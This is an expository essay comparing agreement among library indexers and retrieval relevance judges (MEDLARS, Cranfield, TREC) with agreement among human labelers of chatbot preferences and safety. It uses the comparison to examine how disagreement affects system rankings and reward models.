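Inconsistent indexing matters to searchers only if it makes documents harder to find. Many people in the field assumed that it did and treated consistency as a sign of good indexing. In *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, Cooper (1969) stated two hypotheses about how consistency might relate to quality and gave a counterexample that refuted both. He concluded that consistency scores would reveal little about quality until someone worked out equations for the relationship.

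### Consistent indexing and successful searches

Indexing can become more consistent without making searches more successful, as an invented example (not Cooper's) shows. A topic has two equally suitable headings, A and B. Half of searchers look only under A, and half only under B. If all indexers assign A, they agree perfectly, but searchers who look under B find nothing. If indexers split evenly between A and B, two of them will agree on only half the documents, and each searcher will find half. In both cases, half of all attempts to find a document succeed.

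More generally, if a share s of searchers and a share p of indexers use A, and the rest use B, then:

agreement between two indexers = p² + (1 − p)²

success of a search = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

When half of searchers use term A, the success rate is 50% whatever the indexers do. When 70% use A, success rises to 70% if all the indexers choose A but falls to 30% if they all choose B, even though they agree equally in both cases. Consistency helps if indexers settle on the term that most searchers use, but they may not. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* mentions indexers who rely too heavily on titles, which tends to make their work consistent but bad.

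Some catalogers, however, have held that high consistency goes with effective retrieval. The simulated searches that Stevens describes seem to support them. The indexers in the US National Bureau of Standards test also acted as searchers. When someone else had indexed the items, a search for one term found 58.4% of those the searcher wanted, the same as the rate of agreement on a term. A search for three terms together found only 26.4%, because the other indexer had to have chosen all three.

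That is a serious loss, but the simulation assumes much of its result. Each searcher wanted exactly the items that he or she would have indexed under the term, so a successful search was the same as agreement between two indexers. This sets s equal to p in the formulas above, which makes the formulas identical. Real searchers may think quite differently from indexers. The Bureau also tried the searches on items indexed by a program, and the results were almost as good, at 55.8% for one term and 24.7% for three.

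More consistent indexing should accompany better search results when indexers and searchers share a vocabulary and a sense of what matters. Otherwise, the connection may be weak. The harm from disagreement also depends on how people search, since requiring several terms at once multiplies the chances of a mismatch. Reich and Biever compared two agricultural organizations and concluded that searchers often need broad strategies to find enough material.

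### Why MEDLARS missed articles

A more direct approach is to look for the causes of real search failures. Lancaster (1969), in *MEDLARS*, reported such an analysis of the National Library of Medicine's computerized search service, the forerunner of MEDLINE. Rapp (2008), in *Excellence in Evaluation*, calls Lancaster's study the first use of recall and precision in a large working database. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.

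The study covered 299 requests from actual users, when the database held about 800,000 citations. Saracevic (2008) reports in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* that each user judged a random sample of 25 to 30 articles from the search. To estimate what the search had missed, Lancaster also gave users articles found by other means. Average recall was 58% and average precision was 50%, although some searches did well on both and others had very low recall.

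Lancaster then examined each failure, comparing the full article with its index terms, the user's request, the search the staff had written, and the user's reasons for rejecting articles. The table shows the causes he identified. The first column adds up to more than 100% because a missed article could have several causes.

| Cause | 797 relevant articles missed | 3,038 irrelevant articles retrieved |
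|---|---|---|
| Indexing | 37% | 13% |
| Searching | 35% | 32% |
| Communication between user and system | 25% | 17% |
| Index language | 10% | 36% |
| Value judgment | | 2% |

Indexing contributed to about 295 of the missed articles, but those failures didn't necessarily involve disagreement. Greater consistency might have prevented a miss when an indexer left out a topic that most colleagues would have included, but not when the colleagues would have left it out too. The 37% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the misses that better agreement could have prevented than to an estimate of them.

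Indexing accounted for more of the failures in an earlier test at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues compared four ways of indexing. Each question came from one document, and a search failed if it did not find that document. They attributed 60% of failures to indexing and 17% each to the question and the search. The two studies defined failure differently, so the figures don't show that MEDLARS had better indexers.

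Searches still miss relevant documents when no human indexers are involved. In 1985 Blair and Maron published a test of STAIRS, an IBM system that automatically indexed every word of 40,000 documents for a corporate lawsuit. Paralegals searched until the lawyers said they had enough. Precision was 79%, but recall was only 20%. Blair and Maron attributed the low recall to the size of the file, the limits of indexing natural language, and failures in searching. Gerard Salton, a leading developer of automatic retrieval, replied that such a result was typical of working systems and rather good.

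### The first retrieval test

Recall and precision both depend on relevance judgments, which are people's decisions about which documents are relevant. These judgments are the closest precedent for preference labels. In both cases, a person gives a short verdict on a system's output, and researchers use many verdicts to decide which system is better.

Disagreement over relevance ended the first attempt at such a test, which C. D. Gull reported in 1956. The test compared the subject headings used by the Armed Services Technical Information Agency with the system used by the company Documentation Inc., which indexed documents under single words that searchers combined. Each group indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched for answers to 98 requests, and judged the results.

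One group counted 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but they had mostly picked different ones. Even after each group reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, their agreement was only 30.9%. Because the groups could not agree on which documents were relevant, they could not decide which system had found more of them.

*Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) reports that the groups had interpreted the requests differently and that one took a more liberal view of relevance. Each group also had an interest in the outcome, which probably lowered agreement, but later judges with no system to defend have often agreed at similar rates.

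Saracevic writes that researchers concluded from the failure that they should never use more than one judge to establish the right answers. Most later tests have had one person decide what counts as relevant for each request. This makes a test possible, but it hides the disagreement without reducing it. A developer who collects one preference label per comparison hides disagreement in the same way.

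### How often judges agree

Relevance researchers usually report overlap, which is Hooper's measure applied to the documents each judge considers relevant. Saracevic found that overlap between different kinds of judges tends to be around 30%, though experts in laboratory conditions can reach 80% or more.

Overlap ignores the documents that both judges reject, which are usually the great majority. Averages in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) show the effect in data from TREC, a series of retrieval tests that NIST has run since 1992. The first and second judges gave the same verdict on about 91% of documents. Kappa, calculated from the same averages, was about 0.44, and mean overlap was 0.295. Overlap was higher, at 0.421, in the sample that the second judge read, because the sample contained most of the relevant documents but only a small share of the irrelevant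 ones.

Knowledge of the subject seems to increase agreement. In 1967 Rees and Schultz had 153 people in seven groups judge the relevance of 16 documents on diabetes to three stages of a real research project, and measured agreement within each group.

| Group | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts, researchers | 14 | 58% |
| Medical experts, not researchers | 14 | 56% |
| Scientists | 29 | 55% |
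| Residents | 25 | 51% |
| Medical students | 29 | 50% |
| Medical librarians, searchers | 21 | 44% |
| Medical librarians, not searchers | 21 | 40% |

The most expert group agreed 18 percentage points more often than the least consistent librarians, but only 8 points more often than the students. In another study from 1967, Cuadra and Katter divided 230 psychology students into four levels of experience. The correlations between judges, from the least to the most experienced level, were 0.41, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.44. Having some knowledge of a field may therefore affect agreement more than small differences in knowledge do.

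Rees and Schultz also found that their groups agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of the documents. Two groups can use different thresholds for relevance and still rank documents alike. This is encouraging for preference labels, which record relative judgments. However, each group had at least 14 people, and a group's overall ranking can hide a good deal of disagreement among its members.

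Sanderson reports mixed evidence on whether relative judgments are more reliable than absolute ones. An early experiment by Katter favored absolute judgments. Carterette and colleagues later found relative judgments more reliable, and 99% of those in their study were transitive, meaning that a person who preferred document A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. People whose choices are transitive can still disagree with each other.

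People also disagree with themselves about relevance. In a 1964 study by Resnick and Savage, 46 technical professionals decided which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then did so again a month later. Agreement between the two rounds was 54% for those who saw full documents, 61% for abstracts, 63% for titles and 70% for citations. Different people saw each version, so this ranking may be partly due to chance. Many choices changed even though the participants were judging for themselves and not guessing what another person wanted.

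### Changing the judges

Low agreement would matter less if different judges still picked the same system as the best. Lesk and Salton tested this in 1968 with 48 queries and 1,268 library science abstracts. Eight people each judged the abstracts for queries they had written themselves, then for six queries written by others. Agreement between the two sets of judgments was 30%.

Lesk and Salton scored three retrieval methods using the first set, the second set, the documents in both, and the documents in either. The methods came out in the same order every time. The judges disagreed mostly about documents the methods had ranked low. Documents near the top tended to resemble the query closely, which made them easier to judge, and they counted most toward a method's score.

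Cleverdon got a similar result in 1970 with 19 indexing languages. Three experts in aerodynamics separately judged documents for 42 questions from an earlier Cranfield test. The people who asked the questions had supplied the original judgments. The new rankings of the indexing languages correlated with the original ranking at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with fourteen people. For each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC, the person who had written the topic and two others judged a set of documents. Mean overlap was 30%. Voorhees then ranked 33 retrieval systems under many combinations of the judgments, using one person's judgments for one topic and another's for the next.

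To compare the rankings, she used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and subtracts the number of pairs that change order from the number that do not, then divides by the total:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbors lowers tau from 1 to 43/45, or 0.96. NIST reports an average tau of 0.938 between Voorhees's rankings. With 33 systems, that means about 16 of the 528 pairs, or 3%, changed places. In a second test, on 74 systems, the new judges came from the University of Waterloo. Agreement was also low, at 33%, but the rankings again stayed close.

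The scores themselves were less stable. A strict judge and a lenient one can give the same system quite different precision and recall. So a finding that one system is better than another may still hold with different judges, even when a finding that it retrieves 58% of relevant documents does not.

The most recent repetition, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), used harder material. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged passages for 43 queries from a 2019 TREC test. The queries were short and came with no explanation of what the searcher wanted, and the judges used four grades of relevance. Average overlap fell to about 0.15, yet tau between system rankings was still 0.88 to 0.90. Most systems scored lower with the new judges than with the original ones.

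Parry and colleagues asked their judges to describe what they thought each searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy," one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wondered how the condition would develop. The other judge imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the specific types of this speech disorder, and therefore rejected nearly everything else. Their kappa for this query was 0.06. Two people choosing the more helpful chatbot answer could differ in the same way if the prompt doesn't reveal who is asking.

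### What averaging can and cannot remove

The rankings stay stable for two reasons. If a judge is strict with every system, all the scores fall and the order need not change. Judges' opinions may also favor different systems on different queries, so many of these effects cancel when researchers average over queries.

An invented example illustrates the second effect. Suppose one system truly scores 0.03 higher than another, and a change of judge shifts the difference on each query up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.10. On a single query, the worse system will score higher about 38% of the time. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so the worse system will have the higher average about 21% of the time with 7 queries and about 2% of the time with 50.

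Two studies that Saracevic reviews fit this explanation. In 1992, Burgin compared six ways of representing documents, using 100 queries and four sets of judgments that agreed 40% of the time. The choice of judges often made a noticeable difference for individual queries, but not to the overall results. In their 1996 study, Wallis and Thom compared two systems using only seven queries. Their judges agreed more often, 48% of the time, but which system scored higher still depended on whose judgments they used. The systems' scores were close, which made a change in their order more likely.

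Averaging can't remove a preference that all the judges share. If every judge favors long documents, a system that retrieves long documents will repeatedly gain an advantage, and adding queries will make the wrong result look more certain. Voorhees's use of 14 people probably helped, because one person's habits could affect only some of the topics.

Judges' expertise can also affect how systems rank. Bailey and colleagues compared subject experts who knew the collection well, other subject experts, and nonexpert test participants. According to Sanderson, the two groups of experts ranked systems similarly, but the nonexperts ranked them differently from the first group. A developer therefore can't assume that crowd workers will pick the same medical chatbot as doctors, even with thousands of comparisons. This is an inference from one study of document search, but it is easy to check on a sample.

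Lenient judges also cause more problems than strict ones. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which strict judges kept the rankings stable and lenient ones disrupted them. A likely reason is that relevant documents are rare, so false positives quickly make up much of what a lenient judge marks relevant. The same happens with rare safety labels, so labelers who flag too much could distort a comparison of two chatbots.

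The ranking of systems can also depend on what researchers count as success. In 2001, Voorhees found that the systems best at finding highly relevant web pages were not the same as those best at finding relevant pages in general. Correcting judgments also changed relative scores greatly in a TREC test of legal searching, where people had done much of the work by hand.

In the test by Parry and colleagues, the systems that changed rank the most were those that used large language models or were trained to imitate systems that did. This is possibly because developers had tested their systems against the original judgments for years. Repeated testing of this kind can make a system better at predicting one judge's opinions without making it better for anyone else.

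Parry and colleagues ranked passages by their own judges' average grades and scored this ranking as if a search system had produced it. It scored 0.81 out of a perfect 1 against the original judgments, while the leading systems at the time scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much higher than 0.81 would agree with the original judges better than other informed people do, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that it may have overfitted to those judges. They conclude that a set of judgments can stop being useful for evaluating systems as those systems improve.

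A developer who compares two chatbots over thousands of prompts is in much the same position as the organizers of TREC. If the retrieval findings carry over, labelers can disagree on many prompts and still reliably identify the better chatbot, provided it is clearly better and the labelers don't share a bias. That would not establish whether their labels are also good enough to train a model on.

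### Judges and real users

Stephen Harter argued in 1996 that researchers could no longer assume that differences in relevance judgments had no significant effect on their results. He knew of the studies by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, and Burgin, but mostly dismissed them because they ignored what influences real users. A real user may, for example, already know half the documents, distrust some of the sources, or need an answer that day.

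This criticism applies only partly to the earlier studies. Lesk and Salton's first set of judgments came from the people who wrote the queries. Cleverdon's original judgments came from researchers whose questions arose from their own work, and outside experts' judgments still put the 19 indexing languages in nearly the same order. That is some evidence that outsiders' judgments can replace those of the person who asked, at least when choosing between systems.

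But the researchers in Cleverdon's test were rating documents for a study, and nobody observed whether the documents helped them, so Harter's objection still applies. When the rankings agree, the result doesn't depend much on which judge a researcher picks. The judges may still not value what users need, just as consistent indexers can all choose a heading where few people look.

Search systems can also make use of disagreement. Sanderson reports that Chen and Karger treated two sets of TREC judgments as two legitimate readings of each request and tested a system that deliberately returned varied results. The system found more documents that satisfied at least one of the judges. For the query about cerebral palsy, such a system could list a guide for families beside a clinical classification. A chatbot that gives only one answer has less room to do this, although it can ask who the information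 is for.

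## Agreement measured in preference labels

The indexing record suggests five predictions about people who label AI answers:

1. Trained raters with written instructions will still disagree on a fairly steady share of items, as MEDLINE's indexers did.
2. Raters will agree best on closed, factual questions. MEDLINE's indexers agreed most on check tags.
3. Raters will often contradict their own earlier judgments, though less often than they contradict each other.
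4. Expertise will raise agreement only among experts who judge in the same way. The four indexers in Quebec were all experienced and still disagreed.
5. Ambiguous items will produce much of the disagreement, as *Notes from Underground* did in the Finnish libraries.

These are inferences, and researchers did not collect preference labels to test them. The preference data are mainly relevant to the first, third and fifth. Safety labels are a better test of the second and fourth.

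### Early rates of agreement

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labelers choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The labelers had detailed instructions, a chat room for questions and occasional video calls about disagreements, and the researchers fired the worst performers. Labelers still agreed on only 72% of comparisons, excluding those where one of them had no preference.

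The researchers agreed with each other no more often, at 73%. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, to about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a person's. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or some researchers may have deferred to their colleagues.

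*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a similar result for a much wider range of tasks. About 40 contractors, who were trained and given written instructions for each task, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group's higher agreement is surprising because the test favored people whose labels matched the researchers' own, which should have selected labelers who judged alike.

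The lowest early rate, about 63%, comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). It is the average agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers, not among the crowd workers. Bai and colleagues chose workers for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with others, and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The rate comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample because their own model also did worse on them than usual.

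The students who labeled data for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

These results support the first prediction. When people choose the more helpful or generally better of two answers, they disagree on between a quarter and just over a third of comparisons, even after training. This range may be narrow partly because of which answers were compared. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates varied by 15 points with the difficulty of the comparison, so a developer could raise or lower agreement considerably just by choosing different pairs of answers. Agreement could also fall as chatbots improve and fewer comparisons involve an obviously bad answer.

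### High agreement after filtering

A newer dataset appears to contradict all this. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890, close to perfect agreement. They collected 40,476 comparisons for the chip company Nvidia from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science answers had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-step scale that ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie.

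Wang and colleagues calculated that figure after removing much of the disagreement. They dropped any comparison for which someone had marked both answers as invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three labels closest to each other, and dropped the comparison if those labels were still more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero.

This procedure can make even random labels look consistent. Suppose five labelers each pick one of the six options at random. At least three must favor the same answer, and three labels on the same side of the scale can't be more than two points apart, so the filter always keeps the comparison. Weighted kappa for the three closest labels would be between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the distance assigned between the two slight preferences. With only three random labelers, the filter would remove about 72% of comparisons.

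An earlier dataset with the same scale and much the same filter shows that Nvidia's labelers were not choosing at random. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. Keeping the three closest labels for each comparison, and dropping the 10% of comparisons whose labels were still too far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping comparisons whose average was close to a tie raised it to 0.878. The raw figure is the one to compare with the early rates, and it is close to the kappa of 0.46 that corresponds to 73% agreement on two-way choices.

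Agreement also rose for ratings of single answers. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and finally to 0.791 as the researchers and their vendor clarified the guidelines, removed labelers who often disagreed with others, and discarded outlying ratings. They excluded about half of all the ratings, so the increase can't be credited to clearer guidelines alone.

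The lowest kappa is for MultiPref, a dataset in which labelers could call a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for it. The table lists these figures beside the early ones.

| Year | Study or dataset | Raters | Agreement | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers | 72% | Comparisons without a preference |
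| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Screened contractors | 72.6% | |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened contractors | 77.3% | |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | 63% | Weakest preferences |
| 2024 | *RMB*, helpfulness | Students | 70% | |
| 2024 | MultiPref | Crowd workers | kappa 0.268 | |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | Vendor's labelers | kappa 0.489 | |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | Vendor's labelers | kappa 0.878 | Outlying labels, disputed comparisons, near-ties |
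| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Vendors' labelers, many of them specialists | kappa 0.890 | Outlying labels, disputed comparisons |

The labels in HelpSteer3-Preference may also reflect differences in vendors' habits, like those between indexing organizations. One vendor's labelers handled general, science and coding questions, and mostly called one answer "better." A different vendor's labelers handled questions in other languages, and their overall verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its labelers, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the questions in other languages may have been easier, which could have left less difference between the answers.

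Outsiders can't calculate agreement for many datasets. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that major public preference datasets contain either one person's label for each comparison or a single merged label. They also cite an analysis that found that reports on major models after 2022 included almost no information about who the labelers were or how they were trained.

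### The same labeler twice

A developer can't tell from agreement between labelers whether they hold different preferences or are merely inconsistent. To find out, the developer would have to give the same people the same comparisons again, as Hurwitz did with indexers and book chapters.

Few datasets can be used to check whether labelers are consistent with themselves because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Some early projects did watch for changes over time. In Ziegler and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers at first rated answers from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted during training as the labelers got used to the changing model's answers.

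Stiennon and colleagues checked whether labelers' choices between two summaries drifted over time. Most batches included some comparisons between a person's summary and one from the same basic model, and the share of labelers who preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. Choices may therefore be steadier than ratings. But this doesn't measure each labeler's self-consistency, because a group's average can stay the same while its members change their minds in opposite directions.

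Ghafouri and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though from ratings. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had scored both. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%), and in 44 of these the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

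The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the same paper's mean difference of 23.7 points across all pairs. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average, but the 44 exact repeats differed by only 35. The examples show that people contradict themselves, consistent with the third prediction. It is less clear how often they do so, and these ratings don't measure how often they would reverse a choice between two answers.

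### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues use these contradictions to question what preference labels measure. They argue that developers assume that labelers have preferences about the answers, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining labels from many people recovers the true signal. Other researchers have disputed the third assumption by arguing that people's values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the first two, because no method of combining labels can recover preferences that labelers don't have.

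They divide labels into four types:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference but has to answer anyway. They would exclude such labels or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a labeler forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. It carries some information, but may not hold up in another context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading, which developers should fix at the source.
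- A genuine preference is stable enough to train on. Only at this point does it make sense to ask how a model should handle people with different values.

The second type draws on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others. In some experiments, people chose option A over option B but then rated B higher. Neither response is obviously the true one. If labelers do this too, two developers could hire the same people and still train chatbots toward different answers because one collected ratings and the other collected choices.

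Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats in PRISM as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one repeat, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

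These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general. The 44 cases were selected for large differences between scores, so they leave out everyone who gave the same score twice. The classification depended on a judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that the contradictory scores for greetings were all classified as non-attitudes. The same greeting may also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

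A second analysis used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

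That looks like a plain contradiction, but another example is less convincing. One prompt asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting it. The other comes from someone who claims to be studying penetration testing and asks for the steps. The labeler rated the first as far more harmful, but someone could reasonably rate the second as riskier because it doesn't rule out exploitation.

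Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. The scale may explain part of this. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep severe raters whether or not they are careful.

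When preferences are constructed, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the first answer 75% of the time has a weak preference, which a model can learn like any other. They do not accept this for non-attitudes, where there is nothing to learn. They answer the possible objection that inattention explains unstable labels by pointing out that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology did little to predict who would be. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is or whether filtering out unstable labels produces better models.

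The closest parallel to a non-attitude in indexing is probably a marginal term, which an indexer could include or omit without much thought. Unlike the indexer, who can leave the term out, a labeler without a tie option has to choose one of the responses.

### What labelers disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked at individual comparisons to find out why labelers disagreed. They obtained the separate labels behind two datasets that had previously published only merged ones:

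- MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons. Four people judged each one, from a pool of 189 crowd workers. They could choose either answer or a tie, and marked a preference as slight or significant.
- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, including those that Nvidia had filtered out for high disagreement. Three to five people, from a pool of about 1,000, rated each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of one point between the two ratings as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

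"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" calls a comparison "diverging" if labelers disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since MultiPref's fourth labeler adds another chance for disagreement. Many of the disputes were serious. In 74 of 500 test comparisons from MultiPref and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one labeler who significantly preferred it.

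Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging comparisons and sorted the causes into ten categories. A comparison could have several causes, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column matches each category to the closest cause of disagreement among indexers. These matches are inferences and not part of the study.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Closest cause among indexers |
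|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% | Ambiguous documents and search requests |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Exhaustivity |
| Format | 20% | 32% | None |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Broader or narrower terms |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | None |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% | House rules, or fear of different errors |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | None |
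| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | House rules, or fear of different errors |
| Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% | House rules |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Topics that one indexer overlooked |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this, but assigning disagreements to its categories also takes judgment. Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new comparisons from each dataset, much as indexers assign terms to a document. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as matches. A difference in length is also easy to spot, and it may not have caused the disagreement.

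Standard reward models did not distinguish these disputes from agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained several, including one of the common Bradley-Terry type. It gives each answer a score and converts the difference into a probability that a person will prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores. If a model's scores reflected disagreement, the two answers in a disputed comparison would have similar scores and a probability near 50%. When trained on majority labels from MultiPref, the model gave its higher-scored answer an average probability of 79% where no labeler opposed the majority, 80% on diverging comparisons, and 82% where labelers had significant preferences for opposite answers. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 67%, 66% and 69%, but they were still within three percentage points of each other.

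Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify diverging comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random diverging comparison is ranked as more disputed than a random agreed one. The standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Models that also predicted how much people would differ did better, but the best reached only 0.65.

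Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one model declared a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%).

### How well the causes match

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement among labelers into the data, the task and the people, and notes that these can interact. Causes of disagreement among indexers fit the same scheme. A novel can be ambiguous, a thesaurus can contain near-synonyms, and indexers can have different priorities.

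A prompt with several readings is the closest match. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In one answer, the chatbot described itself as a robust database. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A labeler has to guess which the user wanted, just as the judges in Parry and colleagues' test had to guess who was asking about cerebral palsy.

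Length and detail, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, resembles exhaustivity in indexing. The first indexer in Quebec wanted only the central topics and the fourth wanted everything, and two labelers may differ in the same way about a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about necklaces. But indexers decide how much to write, while labelers judge how much someone else has written. Labelers also don't agree closely on how wordy an answer is. In *HelpSteer2*, the initial weighted kappa was 0.342 for verbosity and 0.472 for correctness.

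The evidence for the fifth prediction is mixed. Ambiguous prompts contributed to only about a fifth of the disputes. These figures also can't show that ambiguity makes disputes more likely, because Zhang and colleagues classified only comparisons on which people disagreed. If a fifth of the other prompts were equally ambiguous, ambiguity would not explain the disputes. Saarti's experiment with novels was more informative on this point because the same people indexed both clear and difficult books.

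The prediction fits the data better if ambiguity includes ambiguity in the question labelers answer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who made a single overall judgment agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. With a single question, each labeler has to decide how much a small risk should count against a useful answer. Much of the disagreement over length and technical level may arise the same way, because "better" doesn't specify for whom.

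Matters of taste have no real counterpart in indexing. One MultiPref prompt asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky," Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Two labelers can understand the request, read both recipes carefully and still like different ones. An indexer would only have to decide whether a recipe's subject heading should be beans or parody. Clearer instructions, such as telling everyone to prefer the shorter one, could make the labelers agree, but their labels would no longer record what they liked.

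The comparison also fails when several answers are good. Indexers can give a document every term that applies, but a labeler who must pick one winner can't record that two answers are equally acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers from three recent chatbots to 107 prompts on locally contested topics. For each prompt, three of the participants marked every answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support.

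Chua and colleagues take this to suggest that people from different cultural backgrounds can hold several answers valid at once. The 79% alone doesn't establish that, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they often refer to local or practical considerations. The figure does show that a forced choice would often have made these participants reject an answer they found acceptable.

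## Agreement measured in safety labels

A safety labeler's work is closer to indexing than a preference labeler's is. She reads one item, decides what it contains, and matches that to categories someone else has defined in writing. Several categories may apply, so two labelers can differ in how many they mark and which ones. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a form much like MEDLINE's check tags. For each chatbot conversation, raters answered "yes," "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and any "yes" meant the conversation was labeled unsafe.

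That makes safety labels a good test of the predictions that raters agree most on closed questions and that expertise raises agreement only among experts who judge in the same way.

### Agreement by type of harm

Agreement varies with the type of harm, roughly as the indexing research suggests. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, compares human labels with those of the AI model GPT-4o. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation. It was 0.61 for both political manipulation and gender and caste discrimination, 0.59 for other misinformation and conspiracy theories, and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. Labelers can usually recognize harmful instructions from the text, but whether something is manipulation depends on someone's purpose.

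This ranking isn't firm, because kappa depends on how common each label is, which may differ between categories. Giving partial credit for near misses also raised kappa for misinformation and conspiracy theories to 0.71, the same as for harmful instructions, so many of the disagreements in that category were between neighboring labels.

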